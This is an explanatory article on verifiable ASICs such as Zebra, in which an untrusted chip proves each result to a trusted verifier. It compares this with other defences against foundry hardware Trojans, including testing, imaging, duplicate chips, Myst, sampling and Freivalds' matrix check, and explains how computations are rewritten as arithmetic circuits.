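# Chips that prove their computations are correct, and the external verifiers that check the proofs

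## Why a chip might have to prove its own results

A verifiable ASIC pairs an untrusted chip, which computes results and proves them correct, with a trusted module that checks each proof before anyone relies on the result. An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) is a chip built for one fixed task. The system suits buyers who want the speed of chips from a modern factory but do not trust the company that runs it. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) presented the first hardware design, called Zebra.

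### Design without a factory

Chip companies used to design their products and make them in their own factories. According to SemiWiki, an industry site, the split between design and manufacturing began with LSI Logic and VLSI Technology, whose customers conceived chips for their own products while the semiconductor company still did the physical design. The split was complete on 21 February 1987, when Morris Chang founded the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), as Nenni recounts in *A Brief History of TSMC Through 2025* (2025). TSMC was a pure foundry, which manufactures chips from other companies' designs and sells none of its own. Chang had watched engineers fail to start chip companies because they could not afford a factory, according to the business school IMD.

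A top-end chip foundry takes rare expertise and billions of dollars, and the cost rises with each generation of chips. In 2016 Wahby and colleagues counted only five nations that had one. A government or chip designer that wants a fast chip therefore usually sends its complete design to an outside foundry, often abroad, and gets finished chips back.

Nothing in that exchange stops the foundry from adding, omitting or altering circuitry. A malicious change to a chip, whether made during design or manufacture, is called a hardware Trojan. In *Verifiable ASICs*, a talk on the same work, Walfish (2016) used the example of a foundry tampering with the chip in an encrypted phone, which lets an eavesdropper listen in. Other Trojans might make a chip return a wrong number after one rare input, or after a certain date. Siddharth Garg, one of Zebra's designers, described the second case in an NYU Tandon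 press release, *Cybersecurity Researchers Design a Chip that Checks for Sabotage*. The chip passes its tests after manufacture and goes to the customer, and "two years down the line it could begin misbehaving." Unlike faulty software, the chip's circuitry can't then be fixed with a patch.

The buyer could have the whole chip made in a factory they trust, but for many buyers that means an old one. Engineers name each generation of chip manufacturing, or technology node, by a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer and more efficient process. In Walfish's talk, 350 nm corresponds to 1997 and 7 nm to 2017. In the 2016 paper's example, India's domestic technology was at 800 nm, which put it 25 years behind the leading factories and made it about 100 million times worse on the product of chip area and energy. With a gap that large, another arrangement could waste a lot of area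 and energy and still be more efficient than using the old factory.

### The parties and the boundary of trust

The principal is the party that wants the chip and decides whom to trust, such as a government or a company that designs chips but owns no factory. It starts with a computation, called Ψ in the 2016 paper, and turns it into two designs.

One design is for the prover, a chip that computes Ψ and proves each result. The principal sends this design to an advanced foundry that it does not trust. The other design is for the verifier, a simpler module that only checks proofs, and the principal sends it to a source it does trust. That source could be an older domestic foundry. It could also be a maker of ordinary processors, since the verifier can run as software. An existing processor would also work if it was made before anyone worried about Trojans.

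An integrator, who works on the principal's behalf, then joins the two modules into a single system and delivers it to an operator, the end user. In use, a computation goes like this:

1. The operator gives an input x to the verifier, which passes it on to the prover.
2. The prover computes an output y and returns it.
3. The verifier puts questions to the prover about how it got from x to y, and checks the answers against each other and against x and y.
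4. If everything fits, the verifier releases y. Otherwise it rejects, and a fail-safe such as a kill switch may take over.

The principal has to trust the verifier's supplier and the integrator, but not anyone who handled the prover before delivery. The prover's design may have been malicious from the start, the foundry may have altered that design, or a thief may have swapped the chip for a counterfeit in transit. The scheme treats these cases alike by assuming that the prover can deviate from the protocol in any way.

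This only works if the prover can influence the verifier only through the agreed connection and has no connection to anything else. Otherwise the prover could disable the verifier or send unchecked outputs to the rest of the machine. It could also leak secrets through another channel while computing every output correctly, and the proofs would not reveal the leak. Wahby and colleagues mention separate power supplies and electromagnetic shielding as possible measures, but they assume this isolation, which anyone building such a system would have to engineer.

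### What the verifier can promise

Verifiable computing, a field with roots in complexity theory, studies how to check a machine's work without repeating it. *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them* (Walfish and Blumberg, 2015), a survey of the field, opens with a line from a 1991 paper by Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy, who imagined a single reliable PC monitoring "a herd of supercomputers" with unreliable software and untested hardware. The survey already lists an untrusted hardware supply chain among the applications.

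A protocol in this field makes two promises. For the computation Ψ, the input x and the claimed output y:

- **Completeness.** If y = Ψ(x) and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts with probability 1.
- **Soundness.** If y ≠ Ψ(x), the verifier accepts with probability less than some small number ε, whatever the prover does.

The number ε bounds the soundness error, the greatest probability that the verifier accepts a wrong output. This probability comes from the verifier's random choice of questions, not from the input, so the bound holds for every input and every wrong output. The same bound therefore applies to a Trojan that activates only on one special input. If the foundry could predict the questions, it could prepare answers that fit a false output, so the verifier has to keep its questions unpredictable.

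The guarantees cover only execution. If the principal wrote down the wrong Ψ, a correct proof will still confirm that the chip executed it correctly. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with program verification, which compares a program with a higher-level statement of what it should do. Here Ψ is fixed, and the verifier checks whether the prover ran it.

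Proof protocols work on arithmetic in a finite field, rather than on programs as programmers write them. A finite field is a finite set of numbers that one can add, subtract, multiply and divide under the usual rules, such as the integers modulo a prime. Modulo 7, the only numbers are 0 to 6, and after each operation one keeps the remainder on division by 7, so 5 + 4 = 2 and 5 × 4 = 6. Dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5, because 3 × 5 = 1. Practical systems use far larger primes, such as 2⁶¹ − 1 (roughly 2.3 × 10¹⁸), which is one of those used in Zebra. A larger field gives a smaller soundness error.

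An arithmetic circuit is a computation written as gates that each add or multiply two such numbers. For example, (a + b) × (c × d), still modulo 7, takes two layers. The first has two gates, one computing a + b and the other c × d, and the second has one gate that multiplies their results. With a = 5, b = 4, c = 3 and d = 6, the first layer gives 2 and 4, and the output is 1. A prover for this circuit would return the 1 and then answer questions about the values in each layer. This is pointless with three gates, because the verifier could redo the computation itself, but it begins to make sense with tens of thousands.

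### From folklore to a hardware design

Nobody seems to have a clear claim to the idea of applying all this to chips. Wahby and colleagues call the high-level notion folklore and cite as an example Chiesa and Tromer's 2010 paper, *Proof-Carrying Data and Hearsay Arguments from Signature Cards*. The paper proposes attaching a short proof to every message between the parts of a system, so that each part can check what it receives and a fault stays where it started. Chiesa and Tromer wrote that this could in principle work at any scale, "from individual chips to whole organizational units." In the accompanying talk, they listed hardware Trojans among their motivations. They contributed a cryptographic construction but did not design a chip.

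Riad Wahby, Max Howald, Siddharth Garg, abhi shelat and Michael Walfish did so six years later. Their paper defined the roles of principal, integrator and operator, gave a rule for when the scheme is worth using, and presented designs for both modules that standard tools can turn into circuits. They believed their system, Zebra, was the first hardware implementation of any proof system of this type, though they evaluated it through circuit synthesis, simulation and a cost model and had not manufactured a chip. Garg said at the time that the team planned to build a prototype in silicon, and a five-year, $3 million grant from the US National Science Foundation supported further work.

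Most people who have heard of the scheme probably know it from press coverage in August 2016, which used different terms. NYU Tandon described a chip with an "embedded module" that proves its calculations correct and an "external module" that validates the proofs. The embedded module is the set of proof circuits inside the untrusted prover, and the external module is the verifier. The terms spread to trade articles, including New Electronics' *A chip that checks for sabotage* and MacGregor's *Self-Checking Chip Hunts Out its Own Defects, Signs of Sabotage* (2016).

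The existing designs are for fixed-function chips, though the coverage may suggest that any chip, including the main processor of a phone or a server, could carry such a module. Zebra's prover computes one arithmetic circuit, fixed before manufacture. The two applications in the 2016 paper are a Fourier-like transform over a finite field and a multiplication step from elliptic-curve cryptography, both of which are naturally expressed as field additions and multiplications. Ordinary software also compares numbers, manipulates individual bits and looks up memory addresses that depend on earlier results. These operations take little work on a processor, but each can expand into a great many field operations. Wahby and colleagues judged that for a normal program over fixed-width integers, the verifier would save work only if an unrealistically large number of copies ran in parallel.

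### Slow provers and fast factories

In software, the record up to 2016 gave little reason to expect that proving computations correct could be worthwhile. For decades the protocols existed only on paper. According to Walfish and Blumberg, the early proofs were so long that generating and checking one would have taken thousands of years. Implementers then sped the protocols up, sometimes by a factor of a trillion over the naive versions, but provers were still very slow. In the systems that Wahby and colleagues reviewed, proving a computation took at least 100,000 times as long as just doing it, and usually more than 10 million times as long. A one-second job takes 28 hours at the lower of those rates and 116 days at the higher. Six years later, Woodcock and colleagues found that the prover's overhead was still the main thing confining such systems to small computations.

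For someone renting computers in the cloud, such a multiplier usually makes proofs impractical, because the prover and verifier run on similar machines. In the chip setting their hardware differs, and the proper comparison is with the native baseline, which means running Ψ directly, with no proof, on a trusted chip made at the verifier's technology node. If that node is old, the baseline is slow and power-hungry, while the prover is made in a much more advanced factory.

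Textbook scaling rules give a rough estimate of this advantage. A circuit's area falls with the square of its feature size, and its energy per operation falls with the cube. Going from 350 nm to 7 nm shrinks the feature size by a factor of 50, so the same circuit should need 1/2,500 of the area and 1/125,000 of the energy. The rules were roughly right when Zebra's designers synthesised a field multiplier at 350 nm and at 45 nm. Energy fell by a factor of about 1,050 and area by about 39, against the 470 and 60 that the rules predict. The designers had to extrapolate their 7 nm figures.

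If proving multiplies the energy of a computation by k, and the better factory divides it by g, the prover uses k/g times the baseline energy. With g = 125,000 and k = 100,000, the bottom of the range for software provers, the ratio is 0.8, which leaves a fifth of the baseline energy for the verifier and the traffic between the two chips. With k = 10 million, the ratio is 80 and the scheme is hopeless again. The gap between factories therefore makes up for the energy of proving only when k is fairly low. Walfish and Blumberg report that one family of protocols had brought k down to between 10 and 100 for certain highly regular computations. Zebra builds on that family, whose provers need no cryptographic operations.

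The factory gap does nothing for the verifier, which sits on the same old node as the baseline. Its saving has to come from the mathematics. The work of checking must grow more slowly than the work of computing, so that for a large enough Ψ the verifier performs far fewer operations than the chip it replaces. The whole condition is then

cost of verifier + cost of prover < cost of native baseline,

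where cost covers energy, chip area and throughput. This is stricter than the usual test in verifiable computing, which asks only whether the verifier saves work. Even so, it leaves something out. Wahby, Ji and colleagues (2017), in *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*, the paper that introduced Zebra's successor Giraffe, pointed out that earlier cost calculations for verifiable ASICs had ignored precomputation, the work someone must do for the verifier that depends on the circuit but not on the input.

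Zebra is measured against an old trusted chip. Even where it breaks even with that baseline, it uses orders of magnitude more resources than running the same computation on the advanced chip without a proof. A principal who already trusts a modern processor would most likely do better to run Ψ on that, because Zebra's advantage depends on the trusted chip being much less advanced than the untrusted one.

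## Choosing between a proof and other defences

A buyer who can't trust a foundry can choose from several defences, and a proof on every output is among the most expensive. The choice depends mostly on what the buyer fears. A Trojan could make the chip return wrong results, leak secrets, or stop working at a bad moment, and a proof protects only against wrong results. Ordinary defects can also cause wrong results. According to *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026), defective chips escape manufacturing tests at least ten times as often as industry targets allow, for every type of computing chip in data centres.

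Many buyers rely on a contract with the foundry and tests of the finished chips. CPS-VO's *Verifiable Hardware*, a description of a US research project on self-proving chips, calls these defences unsatisfactory or unsound. Tests are still a sensible first step, since manufacturers run them anyway.

### Testing and measuring the finished chip

A tester feeds the chip chosen inputs and compares the outputs with known answers. This catches a chip that is wrong on many inputs, but it is much weaker against a Trojan triggered by a single input, because nobody can try every input. At a billion tests per second, trying every value of a single 64-bit input would take about 585 years. Testers therefore pick inputs that exercise as many of the design's gates as possible. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) points out that the Trojan's gates are not in the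 design, so the test generator doesn't account for them. Some researchers add input sequences that are likely to set off a Trojan, but Wahby and colleagues note that these don't help against a Trojan set off by an internal timer.

Other inspectors measure the chip's power consumption or the delay of its signals. Extra circuitry draws current and slows the wires it touches, so comparing the chip with a simulation or with a "golden chip" known to be clean may reveal a Trojan. But clean chips of the same design also differ slightly from each other, and inspectors can't distinguish a small enough Trojan from that variation. Becker and colleagues put the limit at Trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the whole design.

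Testing and power measurement ought to complement each other. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) explains the assumption behind this. A trigger complicated enough to hide from tests needs many gates, which show up in the power measurements, while tests can easily set off a trigger with few gates. A Trojan from the University of Michigan disproved this assumption in 2016.

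### A trigger made from a capacitor

Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, put their Trojan into an open-source processor, the OR1200, and had chips made at 65 nm. They assumed an attacker at the foundry who has only the finished layout and can't enlarge the chip or move its existing parts. Such an attacker still has room to add a Trojan, because a layout always has gaps between its cells.

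The trigger replaces a digital counter with two capacitors, which store electric charge. It watches a wire that rarely switches in normal software. Each time the wire switches, the smaller capacitor, charged to the supply voltage V_DD, shares its charge with the larger one. If the larger one was at voltage V₀, its voltage rises by

ΔV = C_unit × (V_DD − V₀) / (C_unit + C_main),

where C_unit and C_main are the sizes of the smaller and larger capacitors. Each switch therefore closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to V_DD. If that fraction is a tenth, for example, seven switches in quick succession bring the capacitor to 52% of V_DD. Charge leaks away all the time, so occasional switches have no lasting effect. When a program makes the wire switch rapidly, the voltage crosses a threshold and the circuit overwrites the bit that tells the processor whether the current program has supervisor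 privileges. An ordinary user's program can do this. For a version with two triggers in series, it alternates signed and unsigned divisions.

The attack worked on all ten chips that Yang and colleagues tested, at six temperatures from −25 °C to 100 °C. The smaller of their two trigger circuits fired after about seven switches at 120 MHz, and five standard benchmark programs never set off the attack. The smaller trigger circuit takes up about as much space as one ordinary memory cell in the processor's logic, while a digital version needed 91 cells. It drew at most 0.5 microwatts. The processor used 16 to 24 milliwatts when running the benchmarks, and its measured power varied by 3 microwatts either way. The circuit delayed the signal on the wire by 1.2 picoseconds, in a clock cycle of 4,000 picoseconds.

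Designers can try to leave an attacker no room by filling the gaps in a layout or crowding the area around security-critical wires. Trippel and colleagues measured such defences on more than 60 layouts of three designs. Some of the defences were ineffective, and others made it harder to insert a Trojan but left tens to thousands of ways to do it. Bidmeshki, Subramani and Makris, in *Revisiting Capacitor-Based Trojan Design*, also mention various methods that researchers have investigated for finding capacitor triggers, so the 2016 results may overstate how hard this Trojan would be to detect today.

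Yang and colleagues thought the best defence would be some form of runtime verification, which monitors the chip's digital behaviour while it works. Requiring a proof of every output is a strict version of this. If a capacitor flips a bit inside a prover, either the output is still right or the verifier almost certainly rejects it, even if nobody knows the capacitor exists. This wouldn't have protected the OR1200, though, because existing provers don't cover general-purpose processors.

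### Looking inside

An inspector can also open the chip, strip it layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the layout. This finds added wires and transistors quite reliably, but it destroys the chip, so the inspector can check only a sample. If the foundry altered one chip in a hundred and the inspector opens ten, the chance of missing every altered chip is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

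Becker and colleagues designed a Trojan that adds no wires or transistors. Manufacturers dope silicon with traces of other elements, and the type of dopant determines whether a region carries current by positive or negative charges. The Trojan changes the dopant type in a few transistors. In an inverter, a gate that turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, one transistor connects the output to the supply voltage and another connects it to ground. With the wrong dopants, the first connection is permanent and the second never forms, so the gate always outputs 1. Its metal and polysilicon layers still look normal.

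They applied this to a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator produces 128 random bits by encrypting a counter c under a key K, both of which should be unpredictable. The Trojan sets K and all but n bits of c to constants the attacker knows. Becker (2013) reported in a talk that with n = 32 the output still passes the standard statistical tests for randomness from NIST, the US standards institute. An attacker would then have about 4 billion values to try, instead of 3.4 × 10³⁸.

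Trippel and colleagues argue that tests can usually catch doping Trojans because their triggers are so simple, and testers do look for faults such as a gate stuck at 1. Becker's example escaped detection because, for security reasons, the generator's only functional test was built in. That test runs a fixed input and compares a checksum of the result with a stored value. A checksum is shorter than the data it summarises, so some wrong results produce the same checksum as the right one. Trippel and colleagues are probably right about most circuits, but less so about those that designers deliberately close to testers. Microscope inspection has also improved since the first attempts. Yang and colleagues cite later work that exposed doping changes by stripping the chip below the metal layers, at an estimated 16 times the cost of stopping there.

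Recent work suggests that an attacker may not need unusual doping. Designers assemble chips from a foundry's library of standard cells, which perform small logical functions. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) compared electron-microscope images of cells from four technology nodes between 90 nm and 28 nm. In every library they found cells that looked the same from the back of the chip but computed different functions, usually exact opposites. The problem was markedly worse at the smallest node. By swapping such cells, they designed a backdoor for a small processor that gives an attacker higher privileges. The finding depends on the quality of their images, and better imaging might distinguish some pairs. It also suggests an easy remedy, because designers can identify the look-alike pairs in advance and avoid them.

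X-rays might make it possible to inspect chips without destroying any. *Nothing can hide from ptychographic X ray laminography* (2022) describes rotating a sample of a chip in an X-ray beam and lighting it with overlapping spots 2 micrometres wide. The copper wiring scattered the X-rays into patterns on a detector, and a computer reconstructed the three-dimensional structure from the patterns. Laminography adapts this method to flat objects by tilting the axis of rotation. In principle a buyer could check every chip this way, but Dorschel and colleagues note that non-destructive methods so far either need a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, or can't resolve enough detail. A picture of the wiring would also probably miss a change of dopant.

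*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford survey of threats and countermeasures from design through manufacture, found that no single technique gives sufficient protection. It recommends several layers of defence, with the strongest assurance for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. However, inspection at any layer helps only if it finds the Trojan before the chip goes into service. The alternatives below let the buyer use a chip that may well contain one.

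### Chips from more than one foundry

The simplest alternative to a proof is to order the same chip from two foundries, run both on every input and compare the outputs. This catches every wrong output unless both chips make the same mistake. The only trusted part is the comparator, which can be tiny and, if made on an old process node, can be slow to develop faults. The second chip and its manufacturing masks cost a lot of money, but running both chips takes only a small multiple of the energy of running one, while a prover uses orders of magnitude more energy than plain execution.

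Wahby and colleagues object that the foundries might collude, and that few can make the most advanced chips. In 2016, by their anecdotal count, only four would be able to manufacture at 14 nm or below. Two chips made from one corrupted design would also give the same wrong answer. When the outputs differ, the buyer knows only that one is wrong. A third chip allows a majority vote, which is how the Boeing 777's main flight computer handles faults.

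Plain duplication makes leaks more likely, because every chip sees every secret. Mavroudis, Cerulli and colleagues built Myst, a device that avoids this for cryptographic keys (*A Touch of Evil*, 2017). Its board carries 120 smart-card chips in 40 groups of three, and the chips in each group come from different manufacturers. A group's key stays secret as long as one of its chips is uncompromised, even if the other two work together and nobody can tell which chips are compromised.

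To create a key, each chip i picks a random number xᵢ and keeps it secret. The private key is x = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, which no chip ever holds. Each chip also computes Yᵢ = xᵢG, where G is an agreed point on an elliptic curve, and the sum of the Yᵢ is the public key. Before revealing its Yᵢ, a chip must send the others a hash of it, a short fingerprint that commits the chip to that value. Otherwise a malicious chip could wait for the others' values and choose its own so that the sum was a public key whose private key it already knew.

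A message M encrypted under the public key arrives as two curve points, C₁ and C₂ = M + xC₁. Each chip returns −xᵢC₁, and the host computer adds the three results to C₂, which leaves M. If two malicious chips pool their shares, those shares reveal nothing useful about x without the third.

Mavroudis and colleagues measured 119 milliseconds for a decryption and about 517 for a signature. Increasing the group from one chip to ten added less than 0.8% to the decryption time, since the chips work in parallel. Creating a key took about 303 milliseconds longer with three chips than with one, because the chips have to exchange messages. The whole board could do 315 decryptions or 77 signatures per second. The small increase in decryption time doesn't reflect the extra hardware each decryption uses. At 119 milliseconds per decryption, the board's 120 chips could do about 1,000 decryptions per second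 if each worked alone.

If each manufacturer is corrupt with probability p, independently of the others, a group of k chips is secure with probability 1 − pᵏ. For p = 0.1 and k = 3 that is 99.9%. This result depends heavily on the independence assumption, which a buyer of off-the-shelf chips has limited ways to check.

Myst also protects random number generation, where a proof is the wrong defence. A random number has no correct value, so a chip can't prove that it chose one fairly, and a proof would not expose the weak generator that Becker and colleagues designed. In Myst, every chip in the group contributes random bits and the host combines them, so the result is random as long as one chip contributes honestly. However, any chip in such a group can halt the service by refusing to answer, and the method works only for operations that split cleanly into shares. A malicious chip could also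 return a false decryption share, so Mavroudis and colleagues suggest attaching a small proof to each share.

### Running the computation again

A buyer with a trusted but slow processor can let the untrusted chip answer first and have the trusted processor repeat the computation later. If the trusted processor repeats everything, it eventually catches every wrong output, but it has to keep up with the total workload, which is what the buyer wanted to avoid. The untrusted chip then only provides answers sooner.

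Auditing a random sample takes much less computation than proving every result. Suppose the processor repeats 1% of the computations and the selection is hidden from the chip. A Trojan that corrupts 500 outputs has a probability of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of going undetected. One that corrupts a single output goes undetected 99% of the time. Sampling is reasonable against defects and against fraud that is profitable only when repeated. It is a poor defence for a weapon or a signing key, where the attacker may need just one wrong output and finding it the next day is too late.

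Attestation gives a different assurance from a proof. The chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about itself, usually its identity and a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Anyone who trusts the key can check the signature remotely. This catches altered software, and counterfeit chips that lack the key. However, the statement comes from the hardware that the buyer suspects. A foundry can leave the key and the signing circuit intact and put a Trojan in the multiplier, and the chip will sign an accurate statement but return a wrong result when it multiplies.

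Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, treats protecting a finished secure processor from attackers and protecting it from its own supply chain as separate jobs, and considers the second less explored. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), on processors with a protected area for sensitive code, discusses "proof of fabrication" as a separate topic. The methods it covers are encrypting the logic before manufacture and imaging the chip afterwards, so attestation still relies on inspection to guard against a dishonest foundry.

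### Outputs that are cheap to check

For some computations, the verifier can check the answer directly, so the untrusted chip needs no proof circuits. If the chip factors a large number, the verifier multiplies the factors. If the chip signs a message, the verifier checks the signature against the public key. If the chip solves a system of linear equations, the verifier substitutes the solution into the equations.

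Matrix multiplication is the most useful case, and the check is less obvious. Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, published it in the 1970s. The chip receives two n × n matrices A and B and returns a matrix C, supposedly their product. The verifier works in a finite field of p elements, as in the previous section, and does the following:

1. After receiving C, it picks a vector r of n random field elements.
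2. It computes Br, and then A(Br).
3. It computes Cr, and accepts if this equals A(Br).

Multiplying an n by n matrix by a vector takes n² multiplications. The check does this three times, so it takes 3n², while computing AB by the standard method takes n³. For 1000 by 1000 matrices, that is about 3 million multiplications for the check and a billion for computing AB. The verifier has to read 3 million matrix entries anyway, so reducing the number of multiplications further would save little work.

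If C = AB, the check always passes. If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. The check can pass only if row i of D times r is zero. For any fixed values of the other elements of r, exactly one of the p possible values of the j-th element makes this product zero, so a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, that is less than one in 2 × 10¹⁸.

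Suppose a chip must multiply two matrices modulo 7: A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B, with rows (5, 6) and (0, 1). The true product has rows (5, 1) and (1, 1), but the chip returns C, with rows (5, 1) and (1, 2). The verifier picks a random vector r = (2, 3) and computes Br = (0, 3), A(Br) = (6, 5) and Cr = (6, 1). It rejects C because A(Br) and Cr differ. The verifier would have missed this error only if the second element of r had been 0, which happens one time in seven.

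Like the questions in a proof protocol, r must stay unpredictable until the chip has returned C. The arithmetic must also be exact. With rounded numbers, A(Br) and Cr may differ slightly even when the chip has worked correctly, so the verifier needs a tolerance, which could let small errors through.

Freivalds' check covers only matrix products. If a computation alternates these with other operations, the chip has to send the verifier the intermediate matrices, and the verifier has to do or check the operations in between. In long computations, this extra communication and work can outweigh what the check saves. A proof for the whole circuit avoids this because the verifier needs only the input, the output and a fairly short exchange about the layers between them.

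### When to embed a prover

Given these alternatives, a principal has a good case for an embedded prover only if all of the following are true:

- The main fear is a wrong output, and even one could do serious harm before an audit found it.
- The principal can't count on two capable foundries being independent.
- There is no direct check for the output, or the checks would require too much intermediate data.
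- The computation is naturally a large number of additions and multiplications in a finite field.
- The principal has a trusted source for the verifier and someone to integrate it, but that source is well behind the untrusted foundry. For Zebra the gap has to be more than a decade.

These conditions exclude most buyers. On the last two, Wahby and colleagues concede that a principal with a trusted modern processor, or with a computation that translates badly into a circuit, should probably use a trusted processor. Where the trusted processor is old and the computation suits the circuit form, they expect Zebra to outperform it, because Zebra beats a dedicated chip at the old node and dedicated chips far outperform general-purpose processors. They did not measure that comparison, and they left auditing and later re-execution to future work. A principal who could accept either should estimate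 its cost before designing a prover.

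## Writing the computation as an arithmetic circuit

After deciding on a prover, a principal must first rewrite the computation Ψ as an arithmetic circuit that the proof protocol can handle. Zebra and Giraffe require a layered circuit, in which the first layer of gates reads the inputs and each later layer reads only the outputs of the layer before it. To compute a × b + c, for example, the first layer multiplies a by b and also multiplies c by 1, so that the addition in the second layer can read c.

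How much work the verifier saves depends as much on the circuit's shape as on its size. Running a circuit with d layers of G gates each directly takes d × G operations. Leaving out precomputation and constant factors, Wahby and colleagues give the verifier's work as d × log₂ G, plus one unit for each input and output. For a circuit with 20 layers of 16,384 gates, 16,384 inputs and 16,384 outputs, direct execution takes 327,680 operations. The verifier does 280 units of work for the layers and 32,768 for the inputs and outputs, about a tenth of the direct total. If the same gates formed 20,480 layers of 16, with 16 inputs and 16 outputs, the verifier would do about a quarter of the work of direct execution, and constant factors could easily cancel that saving. Designers therefore prefer wide, shallow circuits, and they can widen a narrow one by running many copies side by side.

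### Operations that inflate the circuit

A processor can test whether a number is zero with one instruction, but an arithmetic circuit can only add and multiply. One way to test x is to compute x^(p−1), where p is the size of the field. The result is 0 if x is 0, and 1 otherwise. For example, if p = 7 and x = 3, then 3⁶ = 729, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, this test takes about 120 multiplications by repeated squaring, mostly one after another.

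Finding the larger of two numbers is harder, because the elements of a finite field are not ordered. Modulo 7, counting up from 6 leads back to 0. The circuit has to work on the numbers' binary digits instead, with each bit as a separate field element. This makes bit operations possible, but they take many gates. The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits a and b, which is 1 if they differ, equals a + b − 2ab. That takes four gates, so the XOR of two 32-bit numbers takes 128.

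Memory look-ups take many multiplications because a circuit's wires are fixed. If a program reads entry i of a table and i depends on earlier results, a simple circuit has to compare i with every position, multiply each entry by the result (1 for a match, 0 otherwise) and add up the products. With the zero test above, one look-up in a table of 1,000 entries takes about 120,000 multiplications. Similarly, a circuit computes both branches of an "if" statement and then selects one.

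Even addition can cause trouble, because processors usually work with 32- or 64-bit integers, which wrap around to zero at 2³² or 2⁶⁴, while field elements wrap around at p. If a program relies on the processor's wraparound, the circuit needs a bit-level correction after each addition that might overflow.

### Hints and look-up tables

Checking an answer often takes far fewer gates than computing it, so the prover can supply extra numbers as hints. For the zero test, it supplies a number m, which should be 1/x if x isn't zero. The circuit computes z = x × m and checks that x × (1 − z) = 0. If x is nonzero, this check passes only if z = 1. If x is zero, z is 0 whatever m the prover chose. This test uses two multiplications and a subtraction instead of about 120 multiplications.

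The prover can also supply the 32 bits of a number x. The circuit checks that b × (b − 1) = 0 for each bit b, which only 0 and 1 satisfy, and that the bits, weighted by 1, 2, 4 and so on, add up to x. These checks must allow only one set of bits for each x. Without the first check, a dishonest prover could use "bits" of any size and change the result of a comparison.

In a protocol like Zebra's, each hint is an extra input that the verifier has to read. Wahby and colleagues therefore expect hints to save the verifier work only if the number of operations that need them grows more slowly than the program's running time. Newer systems use a cryptographic commitment, a short string that binds the prover to its hints without the verifier having to read them. Wahby and colleagues' Giraffe paper cites vSQL, which added commitments to Zebra's family of protocols in 2017. But commitments require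 the prover to do cryptography, which Zebra's prover avoids.

Look-up tables reduce the prover's work further. Suppose a table lists all 65,536 pairs of bytes with the XOR of each pair. The prover shows that each pair and result it used appears in the table, so a 32-bit XOR takes four look-ups, one per byte. But splitting numbers into bytes adds work. According to a16z crypto's *64-bit proving for Jolt, without a slowdown*, most systems that prove processor instructions turn each 64-bit value into eight field elements, and the prover must commit to each one and prove it well-formed. In some fields, addition is itself a bitwise XOR, so a gate takes less work than a look-up, according to a16z crypto's *Understanding Jolt*.

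### Two conversions from the Zebra paper

Zebra's two applications avoid most of these problems, but both still needed changes to fit the protocol.

The number theoretic transform (NTT) is a relative of the Fourier transform used in signal processing and cryptography. It takes the N coefficients of a polynomial and returns the polynomial's values at 1, ω, ω², ..., ω^(N−1). Here ω is a field element, and N is the smallest positive exponent for which ω^N = 1. Modulo 5, ω = 2 works for N = 4, since its first four powers are 2, 4, 3 and 1.

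The fast algorithm consists of rounds of "butterflies". Each butterfly takes two numbers x₁ and x₂ and returns x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, each multiplied by some power of ω. To transform the coefficients (1, 2, 3, 4) modulo 5:

1. The first round pairs 1 with 3, which gives the sum 4 and the difference 3. It pairs 2 with 4, which gives the sum 1 and the difference 3, and multiplies that difference by ω to get 1.
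2. The second round pairs the two sums, 4 and 1, to get 0 and 3. These are the polynomial's values at 1 and ω².
3. It also pairs the two numbers that came from differences, 3 and 1, to get 4 and 2. These are the values at ω and ω³.

For 1,024 points, the algorithm needs ten rounds of 512 butterflies, while evaluating the polynomial separately at each point would take about a million multiplications. The rounds map directly to wide layers in the circuit.

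Computing x₁ − x₂ takes two layers if the circuit has only addition and multiplication gates, because it has to multiply x₂ by −1 in one layer and add the result to x₁ in the next. Wahby and colleagues added a subtraction gate, so a round takes two layers instead of three, and a 1,024-point transform takes 20 layers instead of about 30. But the prover then needs circuitry for a third type of gate, and the verifier needs one more precomputed value per layer.

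The transform also uses N/2 different powers of ω. Zebra's circuit takes only ω, ω², ω⁴, ω⁸ and so on as inputs, which is ten numbers for 1,024 points, and multiplies them to get the other powers as it needs them. For example, ω¹³ = ω × ω⁴ × ω⁸. Taking all the powers as inputs would make the verifier process 512 extra numbers for 1,024 points, and computing them all from ω in the obvious way would at least double the circuit's depth. Zebra's method adds no layers and uses at least 25% fewer resources than taking all the powers as inputs.

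The transform length N must also divide p − 1, which limits the choice of field. The prime 2⁶¹ − 1 doesn't meet this requirement when N is a power of two above 2, so the designers used 2⁶³ + 2¹⁹ + 1, which allows power-of-two transforms of up to 524,288 points.

Their other application is point multiplication on the elliptic curve Curve25519. Given a 255-bit number v and a point Q on the curve, the chip computes vQ, the sum of v copies of Q. The standard method goes through the bits of v one at a time, with one doubling and one addition per bit. Each step takes seven layers of about eight gates, so a circuit for all 255 steps would be awkwardly narrow and deep, with 1,785 layers.

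Zebra's circuit covers only five steps, or 35 layers. The system runs the protocol 51 times, feeding each run's output into the next, so the verifier has to handle inputs and outputs each time. To make the circuit wider, Zebra places many point multiplications side by side, with up to 1,147 fitting on a prover chip of 200 square millimetres.

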